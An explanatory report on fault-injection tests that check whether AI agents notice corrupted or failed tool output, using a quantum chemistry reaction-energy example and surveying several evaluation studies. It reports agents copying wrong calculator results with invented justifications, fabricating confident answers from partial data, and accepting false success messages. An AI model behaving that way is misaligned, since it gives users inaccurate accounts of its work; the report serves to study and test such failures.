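# Fault injection tests of whether AI agents notice corrupted or failed scientific tool output

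## What a planted-fault test is and where it comes from

A planted-fault test measures whether an AI agent notices that one of its tools has returned something wrong. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The evaluator deliberately puts an error, called a planted fault, into a tool's output, files or effects. Engineers call this fault injection. The evaluator then lets the agent carry on and afterwards reads the trace, the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. A clean run, which is the same task with no planted fault, shows what the agent does when its tools work.

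### How an agent uses scientific software

A language model reads and writes text, so to run a calculation it writes a command or an input file. A surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model as text. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, describe an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It chooses the settings for a molecule, writes an input file for the quantum chemistry program ORCA, submits the job to a computing cluster, and reads the output file when the job ends.

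A scientific tool returns a mixture of numbers, files and status messages. The most basic status message is the exit status, an integer that a program returns to the operating system when it stops. By convention, zero means success, and job schedulers and scripts rely on it, but a program can return zero even when it has failed. In *RSE of a Quantum Transport Code and its Effects*, Conrads and Di Napoli (2026) report finding a test in their simulation library that tried to open a nonexistent file, printed an error message and then exited with status zero. Any script that checked only the exit status would have counted the test as a success.

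Even an accurate exit code of zero means only that the program reached the end of its instructions, not that those instructions described the right physics. Quantum chemistry programs start from a guess, improve it repeatedly, and report convergence when the improvements become small enough, but they can converge to the wrong solution. In the calculations that Lee and Rondinelli study, the user picks a small set of orbitals (the regions that electrons occupy) for especially careful treatment. The optimizer can gradually swap one of these for an unwanted orbital and converge on an answer to a different problem. When the agent had the full recipe for 558 published excitation energies, it failed to reproduce 180 of them. Most of these failures ran into a limit on attempts, but 51 ended in incorrect solutions.

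Settings can also go missing without warning. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, includes three runs in which the agent put a block of settings under a name that the solver never reads, so the solver ran without them. In such runs, the agents checked row counts and file shapes, which can reveal a truncated file but not a wrong value.

### Loud and silent, planted and natural

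A loud fault comes with an explicit sign of trouble, such as an error message or a refused request. A silent fault produces output that looks like the result of a normal, successful call. The distinction depends on what the agent can see, so the same defect can produce both kinds of fault. For example, Conrads and Di Napoli dealt with a program that used a variable before it had been given a value. On one type of processor the program never finished, which somebody was bound to notice, but on another it reliably finished with incorrect output.

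Natural errors are errors that nobody planted. They can come from the software, the data, the instrument or the agent's own use of them. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for silent natural errors in 15 biology tools. Their standard example is a database interface that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports on as if they were the full set. They confirmed 91 failures by hand, including 52 in the database interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the thin layers of code that connect an agent to such an interface. Because they searched where the documentation already suggested problems, the count doesn't show how often a typical call goes wrong.

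An agent, like the software it runs, can make mistakes that produce no error message. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) reports on a simple chemistry agent that optimized the shape of a molecule but never checked for imaginary vibrational frequencies, the standard sign of an unstable shape. In Lee and Rondinelli's replication test, ORCA averaged over electronic states using different weights from the program that produced the reference values. The agent's instructions mentioned this difference, but the agent overlooked it for 56 states, where the average error was 45 thousandths of an electronvolt. For the 22 states where it corrected the weights, the average error was 8 thousandths.

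Someone has to find a natural error before an evaluator can score whether the agent noticed it. Scoring is far easier with a planted fault, because the evaluator already knows where it is and what the correct value was. However, planted faults may differ from natural ones.

### A running example

Suppose a chemist asks an agent for the energy of a reaction in which two molecules, A and B, combine into a product C. The agent calls a quantum chemistry tool once per molecule and computes

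reaction energy = E(C) − E(A) − E(B).

All numbers in this example are invented. The energies are in hartrees, the usual unit of such programs (one hartree is about 2,625 kilojoules per mole). The correct values are −150.300 for A, −80.200 for B and −230.540 for C. The reaction energy is therefore −0.040 hartree, or about −105 kilojoules per mole, which means the reaction releases energy.

*El Agente Quntur* (2026), which describes a research agent for quantum chemistry, lists failure to converge and running out of allotted computing time among the typical troubles of such jobs. The example uses four faults of this everyday kind:

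| Fault | What the agent reads | Reaction energy, hartree | In kJ/mol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | Three correct energies | −0.040 | −105 |
| Wrong value | −80.260 for B | +0.020 | +53 |
| Truncated output file | −230.470 for C, the last energy before the file breaks off | +0.030 | +79 |
| Crashed job, old file left behind | −150.210 for A, from an earlier and cruder calculation | −0.130 | −341 |
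| "Converged" after a failed calculation | −230.505 for C, from the last unfinished iteration | −0.005 | −13 |

The wrong value differs from the right one by less than a tenth of a percent, but it makes a reaction that releases energy appear to absorb it. Reaction energies are small differences between large numbers, so an error that looks harmless in the tool's output can make the calculated reaction energy badly wrong.

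The four faults differ in how much counterevidence they leave, meaning information the agent can see that is enough to contradict the faulty output. A truncated file lacks the closing lines that the program prints after every complete run. The old file is complete and well formed, but its date and settings belong to another calculation. The scheduler may also have reported the crash, in which case the fault was loud until the agent opened the file and stopped considering the crash. The false "converged" message may come with an iteration log in which the energies are still falling. The wrong value for B may leave no counterevidence unless the agent repeats the calculation.

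An agent that subtracts −80.260 and reports +53 has adopted the fault. Running B again, or opening the raw output to compare, is a re-check. Telling the chemist that the value for B looks wrong is disclosure. The agent might also make a silent correction, using −80.200 without re-checking or mentioning the tool. The chemist would then get the right number but never learn that the tool is broken.

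### Precedents in computing and at LIGO

Engineers were injecting faults into computers long before language models existed. In *Fault injection for dependability validation*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) injected physical faults into prototype computer systems to test whether their fault-tolerance mechanisms worked, and they tried the method on part of a railway signalling system. In the 1970s, software testers seeded programs with known bugs and used the share they found to roughly estimate how many of the unknown bugs they were finding.

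Much of the vocabulary comes from this tradition. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how the failure of one component becomes an external fault for any system that depends on it. An agent depends on its tools in this way, and the test checks whether a tool's error reaches the agent's answer. The paper also separates signaled from unsignaled failures, which is close to this report's distinction between loud and silent faults. It uses "false alarm" for a warning when nothing has failed, which for an agent means reporting a fault in a clean run. The older literature uses "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers nothing at all, which an agent would probably notice.

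Physicists have also planted fake signals in their data. LIGO is a pair of detectors in the United States that search for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Its scientists worried that their analysis might miss or mishandle a real signal, so a few of them secretly added fake ones to the data. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) sets out the rules, under which there would be few fakes or none, and the analysts would not know whether there were any. Because there might be none, the analysts could not assume that any candidate must be a fake, or that there had to be something to find.

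One of these early fakes fell in a period of strong ground motion at one site. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that a data-quality rule excluded the whole period, including the fake signal. The team had a further procedure for checking significant candidates that such rules might have removed, but someone revealed the fake before the analysts reached that step, so nobody learned whether the procedure would have worked.

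The best-known case came on September 16, 2010, when a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration describes it in *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*. The analysts knew the signal could be fake but treated it as real. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, wrote a discovery paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On March 14, 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

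The analysts found the planted signal, but the details they reported didn't match the plan. They concluded that two black holes were merging in the direction of Canis Major, while the plan called for a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. The mismatch arose because the team that planted the signal used old injection software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error at one detector. Grading the analysts against the plan would have penalized them for reading the data correctly. An evaluator who plants a wrong energy runs the same risk, and needs to check what actually reached the agent.

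### "Tools Fail": the first broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) took up this question for language models in *Tools Fail*, an early study of silently faulty tools. The models they tested have long been superseded, but the design is still worth knowing in detail because it separates several things that are easy to confuse.

Most work on tool use at the time assumed that a correct request gets a correct answer and that tools report their errors with a message. Sun and colleagues pointed out that a tool's output can also be wrong because the tool lacks context or is itself flawed. They counted an error as critical only when it was large enough to hurt performance on the final task. A model has to detect such an error, work out its source and plan a recovery. The study concentrated on detection.

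The main experiment used a calculator. A program generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three integers and two operations from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The integers ran up to 20, 100 or 1,000 in size, depending on the difficulty. The prompt showed the model the problem and the calculator's result, which the researchers had corrupted in one of three ways. For a correct answer of 25, they might change a digit (21), change the magnitude (205) or flip the sign (−25). The model did not call any tools itself, so the experiment tested how it read tool output more than how it acted as an agent.

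The researchers first measured how well each model did the arithmetic alone, using the best of three prompts, and how well it did with a working calculator. They then tested it using the broken calculator, with and without a short warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and that the model should verify the output. In a separate task, the model only had to accept or reject the calculator's result. This task mixed 300 correct results with the 300 wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%.

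| Model | Alone (best prompt) | Working calculator | Broken, no warning | Broken, warning | Accept/reject, no warning | Accept/reject, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 99 | 23 | 53 | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 98 | 76 | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Command-R | 63 | 86 | 16 | 14 | 62 | 64 |
| Command-R+ | 77 | 94 | 57 | 76 | 83 | 89 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 90 | 98 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 94 |

*Percentage correct. The four right-hand columns come from prompts without worked examples or a request to reason step by step.*

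Every model did worse with a broken calculator than with no calculator. GPT-3.5 solved 85% of the problems without a calculator but only 23% when given a wrong result. The models tended to copy the faulty number, often with an invented justification. Yet GPT-3.5 judged 79% of results correctly when that was its only task. Much of the problem was therefore in applying this ability while doing another task, as agents have to do.

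The short warning helped four of the five models, and GPT-3.5 improved most, by 30 points. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81% and Command-R+ from 60% to 84%. Two longer interventions, a checklist and a confidence score for the calculator, did not reliably help more than the warning. The researchers computed the confidence score from the distance between the true and corrupted answers, so it gave the models a little information about the true answer. Gemini-1.5 still did worse with the score (76%) than with no warning.

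In the accept/reject task, warnings also pushed the two smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, towards rejecting everything, including correct results. Without the 300 correct results in the task, this would have looked like better error detection.

How often models rejected a wrong number correlated much more strongly with how different it looked as a string of characters than with how far off it was in value. Rejection fell sharply for answers above a million. Models also caught more errors on problems they could solve themselves, although the larger models caught most errors even on problems they had failed. These results suggest that models would struggle with the reaction energy, because −80.260 differs from −80.200 by a single character and no model can work out the right value without tools.

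The second experiment used natural faults instead of planted ones. It took outputs from two modules of a simulated robot that carries out household instructions in the ALFRED benchmark. The object detector might mistake a tomato for an apple, and the action planner might send the robot into an obstacle. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro received the robot's view and task and had to accept or reject 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

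Scores were much lower here. On the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and penalizes both missed errors and needless rejections, GPT-4o and Gemini scored 43 and 49 on the planner and 68 and 60 on the detector without a warning or step-by-step reasoning. The best prompts raised the planner scores to 60 and 65. The short warning, which had helped a lot with arithmetic, barely helped here. Gemini's planner score rose from 49 to 55, but GPT-4o's went from 43 to 42, and neither detector score changed. The models also rejected many detector outputs whose mistakes did not matter to the task.

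The experiments differ in their models and tasks as well as in whether the faults were planted or natural, so they don't establish that warnings work on planted faults and fail on natural ones. Judging a photograph, for example, takes a different skill from checking a sum. The specific scores also don't indicate how current systems perform, but later agents still adopt faulty outputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RITE* that silent errors roughly halved the task success of ten recent models.

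## Choosing which faults to plant

The broken calculator's only fault was that it returned wrong numbers. Scientific software can also stop partway through a file, crash without an error message, or report success after a failed calculation. An evaluator has to decide which of these faults to imitate and how much evidence of them to leave. The choice matters because the same agent can handle nearly every fault of one kind and miss more than half of another.

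Troubleshooting guides are a good place to look for faults. The instructions that Lee and Rondinelli gave their chemistry agent list problems in the order it should rule them out. The list starts with failed job submissions, broken computing nodes, expired time limits and missing output files, then moves to calculations that don't converge, and then to calculations that converge to a chemically wrong answer. Such failures are common. *LatticeMind* (2026) cites a series of more than 12,000 molecular calculations in which 25.1% failed before automated error correction and 1.2% after it. Figures like these can only include failures that a person or script recognized.

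### Wrong values

The simplest recipe multiplies or divides the correct number by a factor. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used it on a tool that runs Python code. For each of 300 arithmetic problems they drew a percentage p, computed

r = 1 + p/100,

and then multiplied or divided every number that the code printed by r. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign. For the milder errors p ran from 1 to 100, so r lay between 1.01 and 2. For the severe ones p ran from 101 to 10,000, so the largest factor was 101. They drew p on a logarithmic scale, which puts about half of the milder errors below 10%. The factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the same code again gave the same wrong answer. An agent could still expose the fault by printing a number it already knew.

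Percentages need care in chemistry. Suppose a program returns a total energy of −46.2465 electronvolts. A 1% shift turns this into −46.7090, which still looks like a normal total. But the shift is 0.46 electronvolts, or about 45 kilojoules per mole, and that can swamp a reaction energy. The molecules in the running example have much larger total energies, so the same percentage does far more damage. Here is what happens when the evaluator changes only the energy of B:

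| Change to B's energy | What the agent reads, hartree | Reaction energy, kJ/mol |
|---|---|---|
| None | −80.200 | −105 |
| Multiply by 1.0001 | −80.208 | −84 |
| Multiply by 1.00075 | −80.260 | +53 |
| Multiply by 1.01 | −81.002 | +2,000 |
| Divide by 1.01 | −79.406 | −2,190 |
| Multiply by 1.01 and reverse the sign | +81.002 | about −423,000 |

A single chemical bond typically has an energy of a few hundred kilojoules per mole, so a chemist would reject the last three results immediately. Even the mildest error in Yang and colleagues' recipe is therefore crude for this task, although −81.002 looks harmless by itself. Other recipes are cruder still. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) moved numbers by 20% to 60%, which for B would mean an error of 16 to 48 hartree.

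It is easier to decide how wrong the final answer should be and work backwards. To make the reaction appear to absorb energy, the evaluator has to lower B's energy by more than 0.040 hartree, or about 0.05%. Raising B's energy instead would exaggerate the energy release and leave the chemist's basic conclusion intact. Multiplying all three energies by 1.01 would only move the reaction energy from −105 to −106 kJ/mol.

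A reversed sign can be very easy or very hard to notice, depending on the quantity. Total energies of molecules are negative, so a value of +80.200 is clearly wrong. *AutoDFT* (2026), an automated system for calculations on solids, includes a positive energy among its standard warning signs. But reaction energies can have either sign, so changing −105 to +105 still leaves a plausible value.

A more realistic kind of wrong value is one that was once correct or is easily confused with the correct answer. For web search, Yang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a value of this kind, for example giving Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. They compared these values with answers borrowed from unrelated questions, such as "11", and with invented names and implausible numbers. Mazumder and Lia (2026) also used an outdated value in *AgentCheck*. When an agent asked for India's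 current population, the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion, and only the year in the response showed that the figure was old.

In chemistry, the tool could return a property at a nearby temperature or the energy of a similar molecule. Suppose that instead of B's energy it returns −80.190, the energy of an isomer of B (a molecule with the same atoms arranged differently). The reaction energy becomes −131 kilojoules per mole, which no plausibility check would catch. However, the output may still contain the isomer's structure, which the agent could use to notice the swap. Real systems have to look for this problem. *Cloudra* (2026), which explores reaction mechanisms, checks whether a calculated structure belongs to a different species from the one requested.

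Testers can also corrupt labels and units. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) describes shifting a block of table cells by one row or column, swapping column headers, and converting values to another unit without changing the label. In the running example, a tool might return the reaction energy as −25 kilojoules per mole when the correct value is −25 kilocalories per mole. Both values are plausible. Swapping the labels of A and B would not change the result, because the formula subtracts both energies.

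The evaluator also has to decide how thoroughly to make the change. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the search results so that the planted answer fitted the surrounding text, and they excluded results that still contained the correct answer. Mazhar and colleagues mostly altered the extracted tables and text, leaving the original files intact. A chemistry program may print its final energy in several places, so editing only one leaves a contradiction for the agent to find. Such a contradiction can be useful if the evaluator intended it.

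### Truncated and partial files

To truncate a file, the evaluator keeps the beginning of the tool's output and discards the rest. This imitates a calculation that ran out of time, an interrupted download or a full disk. It also imitates a database interface that returns only part of the records, like the one Singh and colleagues describe.

Where the file is cut largely determines how hard the fault is to notice. A cut in the middle of a record will often make the next program fail, which makes the fault loud. A cut between records leaves a shorter file that still opens normally. In the running example, the output for C breaks off after an early step, so the last energy in the file is −230.470. The agent can notice that the program's usual closing lines are missing. A plain table of numbers has no closing lines, so the clue might be a record count in the header or a gap in the expected range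 of temperatures.

The effect of a fault also depends on the task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Losing half the rows will almost certainly make a total wrong, but it might not change an average much. An evaluator who wants a fault with consequences should therefore check that the missing data changes the answer.

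Smaller omissions leave less to notice. The faults Kraishan planted included dropping one element from a list. Mazhar and colleagues' catalogue includes removing a single qualifier, such as "excluding tax", from a document. A scientific version might delete a program's one-line warning that its result is unreliable.

### Silent crashes

To plant a silent crash, the evaluator stops the calculation, suppresses the error message and lets the agent carry on with whatever remains. In the running example, that is the old file for A, which the agent can recognize by its date and settings. The fault is harder to notice when the old calculation is more similar to the new one. If both used the same method on slightly different structures, the settings would match and the energy might be wrong by only a few kilojoules per mole.

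A tool that crashes sometimes returns an empty result. AgentCheck includes this fault, and an agent passes if it treats the result as missing data instead of a negative finding. In chemistry, for example, an empty list of imaginary frequencies suggests a stable molecule, but a badly written script might also return an empty list if the frequency calculation never ran.

The evaluator must also decide whether each fault persists when the agent tries again. Kaynar and colleagues set a rule for each of their faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries, while damaged data came back damaged every time. If a silent crash is temporary, the agent can get the right answer by repeating the job, but if it is permanent, the best the agent can do may be to find another source or tell the user that the calculation failed.

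Faults that leave the error message in place are a useful comparison, but planting many kinds of them adds little information about whether agents notice faults. Kraishan's agents treated timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters as problems in 91% to 92% of runs. The final results differed much more. Agents reached the same final state as in a separate clean run about 60% of the time after a timeout or a renamed parameter, but only 40% of the time after losing a tool. Two clean runs reached the same final state 63% of the time.

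### Misleading success messages

In some faults, the calculation or update fails, but the agent reads that it worked. The evaluator can replace "not converged" with "converged", or block a change to a file and return the usual confirmation. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests agents on the software platform GitLab, includes a forged verification, in which the agent reads the result of a check that never ran. The benchmark also returns error messages after changes that went through. An agent that trusts such a message may make the same change twice.

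Tool failures also occur without being planted. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) applied an automatic detector to 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools. The detector flagged 0.8% of them, including some that contained error messages even though the connection had marked them as successful. Not every flag was a true failure, so the real rate is uncertain.

The clues are in the output the evaluator leaves unedited, such as the falling energies in the running example's iteration log. AutoDFT checks for other signs that an evaluator could leave in a log, such as an energy that keeps switching between rising and falling, or forces above 100 electronvolts per ångström. A short script can find these signs, so an agent that misses them has failed a fairly easy test. Removing them from the log makes the test harder, but it may also remove the last evidence against the message.

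When the false message concerns a saved file or a database update, the clue that it is false may lie outside the message. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the true state, reveal it only after the agent has acted on the error, or never reveal it. The agent's choices therefore affect how much of the evidence it sees.

Agents may fail to act on a fault even when the output contains a visible clue. In nine runs of a chromium nitride workflow in *CompMat-Bench* (2026), one program's output contained an anomaly that an experienced researcher would notice, but the agents continued to the next calculation without correcting the settings. The anomaly was not planted, so it is a good model for a planted fault with a fair but undramatic clue.

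### How much the kind of fault matters

Kaynar and colleagues compared nine faults in ordinary office-style work with files, databases and web services. They wrote 30 tasks, each needing at least two to seven tool calls, and gave the agents eight tools. Many of the conditions were real, so when a task denied access to a file, for example, the operating system itself refused the request. The four agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to that task, for 2,100 faulted runs in total.

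A separate language model compared the final answers with the known correct ones. It labeled a response a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if the agent reported the data as unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
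| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
| Program exits with an error code | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

*Percentage of runs for the four agents together, including some in which the fault never took effect.*

Partial data led to confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, more than twice the rate of any other fault, and it was the worst fault for every agent. Denied permission led to honest failure in 78.1% of runs, but agents had few ways to succeed and found the correct answer in only 6.6%. When the researchers let agents change the permissions themselves, which they had previously blocked, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The rate of honest failure therefore depends partly on whether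 the evaluator leaves a workable route to the answer, so comparing the two faults does not by itself show that agents are more honest about denied access than about plausible but incomplete data.

A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers varied only what the tool returned, and kept the tool, the point of injection and the behaviour on retry the same. They used 27 tasks with the same four agents and three attempts each.

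| What the tool returned | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2 | 22.8 | 42.0 |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 16.0 | 23.5 | 60.5 |

This is good evidence that the content itself affects fabrication. The first table obscures the fact that honest failure hardly changed. Compared with an outright refusal, partial data mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Many agents looked for the data elsewhere after a refusal, but partial data gave them no obvious reason to look. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a refusal, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 37% and 33%.

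Kaynar and colleagues also concluded that the fault type matters more than the model. In their data, the fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, so most of the variation came from other things, such as the task and chance. The comparison also depends heavily on partial data, which accounts for about 78% of the variance between faults, as calculated from the published rates. The other eight faults have fabrication rates from 6% to 16%, a narrower range than the 5.5% to 26% across the four models. The researchers also couldn't apply every fault to every task, so some of the difference between faults may come from the tasks. The ranking could easily reverse with a different selection of faults or models, so it is safer to conclude that partial data is unusually dangerous.

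AgentCheck found a similar pattern with different faults. Mazumder and Lia wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults, and ran five agents on them. Four of the faults were execution failures, such as timeouts and denied permissions, and the agents passed 184 of 200 tests with these faults. Another four were data-quality faults, namely outdated values, contradictions between tools, answers to the wrong question, and empty results, and the agents passed only 95 of 200 tests with these. Every agent did worse on the data-quality faults than on the execution faults. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, passed 39 of 40 execution tests and 15 of 40 data-quality tests. In the census scenario, three of the five agents presented India's 2011 population as current.

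The two groups of tests had different pass rules, though. An agent could pass most execution tests by reporting a visible error, but to pass the tests with outdated values it had to question the data unprompted. Mazumder and Lia also wrote all the data-quality scenarios, and they describe the finding as a hypothesis. Kraishan applied one rule to all faults, whether the agent treated the tool's result as a problem, and still found a gap. Agents did so for 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the clean runs where the relevant call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion.

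Evaluators can limit their influence on a test by copying faults from real incidents. Outcome Monitors did this, and its fault writers did not know the detector's vocabulary. The detector caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that were in plausible text. Choosing faults to suit the detector could have made it look much better than it was.

### What each fault can test

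*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) lists faults with the signal each one leaves in the trace and how hard each fault is expected to be to diagnose. For a corrupted tool output, the signal is a difference from the clean run, which only the evaluator can see. A test of whether the agent notices the corruption must therefore include a clue the agent can access.

The choice of fault also limits what the evaluator can claim. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) uses explicit failures to test recovery and wrong but plausible outputs to test verification. An agent that recovers from every timeout could still accept wrong energy values, so passing a timeout test doesn't show that it checks its results. The table extends this distinction to the faults in this section.

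| Fault | Scientific example | Remaining clue | Claim the fault can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong value | −80.260 for B | A repeated calculation or the unedited raw output | The agent re-checks plausible numbers that its answer depends on |
| Reversed sign | +80.200 for B | Total energies of molecules are negative | The agent applies basic physical knowledge |
| Value for a neighbour | The energy of an isomer of B | The structure printed in the output | The agent checks that a result belongs to the right molecule |
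| Wrong unit label | −25 kJ/mol where the correct unit is kcal/mol | The three energies, from which the agent can recompute the result | The agent cross-checks units |
| Truncated output | The file for C stops after an early step | Missing closing lines | The agent checks that a file is complete before using it |
| Missing records | A database returns its first page only | A stated record count or a second query | The agent checks coverage before calculating totals |
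| Crash with an old file left behind | An earlier, cruder energy for A | The file's date, job number and settings | The agent confirms that a file came from the job it ran |
| Crash with an empty result | An empty list of imaginary frequencies | No sign that the frequency calculation ran | The agent distinguishes "none found" from "not calculated" |
| False "converged" message | An unfinished energy for C | An iteration log in which the energy is still falling | The agent compares a status message with the evidence |
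| Crash with an error message | The scheduler reports an expired time limit | The message itself | The agent responds to explicit errors |

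## Making sure the agent could have noticed

If the tool returns −80.260 for B every time the agent asks, and the agent has no other way to get the energy, it will report that the reaction absorbs 53 kilojoules per mole. That is the best answer anyone could give with that information, so the evaluator should not count the run as a failure to notice the fault. Before running a test, the evaluator has to establish that the agent could detect the fault.

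Sometimes faulty output comes with evidence that contradicts it, such as when a tool prints "converged" above an iteration log that shows otherwise. An agent that accepts this output has overlooked or dismissed evidence it was shown. In other cases, the agent can get the evidence only by doing more work, such as repeating a run. If it accepts the output without looking, that is a different weakness and sometimes a reasonable choice, because checking everything takes time. If the agent has no way to get the evidence, the test doesn't measure its vigilance.

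### What counts as counterevidence

To tell these cases apart, *SSCBench* lists the observations that would refute each planted fault. An observation counts as valid counterevidence only if it meets five conditions, which carry over to chemistry fairly directly.

| Condition | Requirement | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the faulty output | The program's raw output, when the fault is in a summary of it |
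| Entity | The observation concerns the same thing | An energy for B itself, not for an isomer |
| Scope | It concerns the same state or request | The same structure, method and settings |
| Independence | The fault has not changed the source to match | An iteration log that the evaluator left unedited |
| Sufficiency | It contradicts the fault, given what the agent can know about the task and tools | A log that ends with changes far above the stated tolerance |

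Evaluators can easily misjudge whether an agent has enough evidence to notice an error, because they already know the answer. In some cases, the agent sees a false payment type next to the payment method's correct identifier. Someone with access to the whole database might notice that identifiers follow a naming pattern, but the researchers did not count that pattern as evidence unless the agent had been given a way to know what it meant. Evidence can also be incomplete by itself. For example, a product record lists the valid options for a product, but the agent can use it to rule out a false option on an order only if the agent can tell which version of the product the customer ordered.

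The researchers then locate four moments in each run:

- T_F: the faulty output reaches the agent.
- T_E: the last necessary piece of counterevidence comes into the agent's view. This can happen before T_F.
- T_S: the agent first uses the affected fact after the fault, correctly or incorrectly.
- T_U: the agent first relies on the faulty version.

In the running example, T_F is when the agent reads that the calculation for C converged. T_E is when it reads the iteration log, and T_S is when it uses an energy for C in the subtraction. If that energy is −230.505, T_U is the same moment as T_S. The agent has the evidence in time if it opens the log before subtracting, but not if it opens the log only after reporting −13 kilojoules per mole.

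The main comparison uses T_S because agents that never adopt the fault have no T_U. A case enters the benchmark only if some legal course of action puts T_E before T_S. The researchers prove this by recording such a course of action, with the fault in place and using only the tools, permissions and information the agent has. It does not have to complete the task. If they find none, they leave the case out as unresolved, because they might have missed one. To find 30 acceptable cases for one type of fault, they had to go through the first 84 candidates on their list.

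This requirement doesn't account for how many steps or how much computing time a check needs. Reading a reservation takes one call, but repeating a large quantum chemistry calculation can take days. For a scientific test, the evaluator should also confirm that the check fits within the agent's limits on both.

### What agents did when they could have checked

SSCBench contains 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, built on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each of five agents attempted a faulted case only after solving the clean version. This produced 1,191 faulted runs. The main results use each agent's first run of each case.

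Two of the faults contradicted other information the agent could see. One changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outward flight, and agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. The other was the false payment type, which agents adopted in 89 of 150 runs. Agents can therefore fail to use evidence they have been shown, even when they only need to compare two dates.

For the other two faults, the agent's actions affected when the evidence arrived. When the fault was a false option on an order, the evidence arrived before first use in 40 of 91 runs, after first use in 49 and never in two. Among the runs scored for adoption, agents adopted the false option in 15 of 25 where the evidence arrived before first use and 32 of 33 where it arrived after.

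The remaining fault was a false success message. The tool confirmed a change to a reservation without making it, so an agent could discover the problem by reading the record back. Agents accepted the message as true in 101 of 141 runs (72%).

| Agent | Runs | Saw the unchanged record before first use | Saw it afterwards | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
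| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| All runs with adoption | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

*Counts for individual agents follow from the published percentages.*

Of the 101 adoptions, only 17 happened after the agent had seen the unchanged record. In another 27 the agent saw it too late, and in the remaining 57 it never did. Agents adopted the message in all 84 runs where they had not seen the record in time, but in only 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where they had. The 72% figure measures how often a false message gets through, while the 30% figure measures only how often agents rely on a message they have already seen contradicted. DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs don't count toward the 30% figure, because it never read the record before or after using the message.

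The gap between 30% and 100% does not prove that the evidence made the difference, because agents chose whether to look and nearly all the early readings came from two models. A paired experiment gives a better idea of what makes agents look. It compared 115 matched pairs of runs from four agents, with and without a cue to read the reservation back. Removing the cue reduced the number of runs in which the agent read the record from 61 to 18, and the number in which it did so before first use from 54 to zero. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. Much of the apparent vigilance depended on the cue, so evaluators should report any such prompts in their tools and instructions.

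In another experiment, the researchers made the true record agree with the fault, so the agent had no discrepancy to find. Adoption rose from 47 to all 56 pairs for reservation changes and from 22 to all 25 for order options. An evaluator who had not checked whether the faults were discoverable could easily present these 100% adoption rates as proof that the agent was careless.

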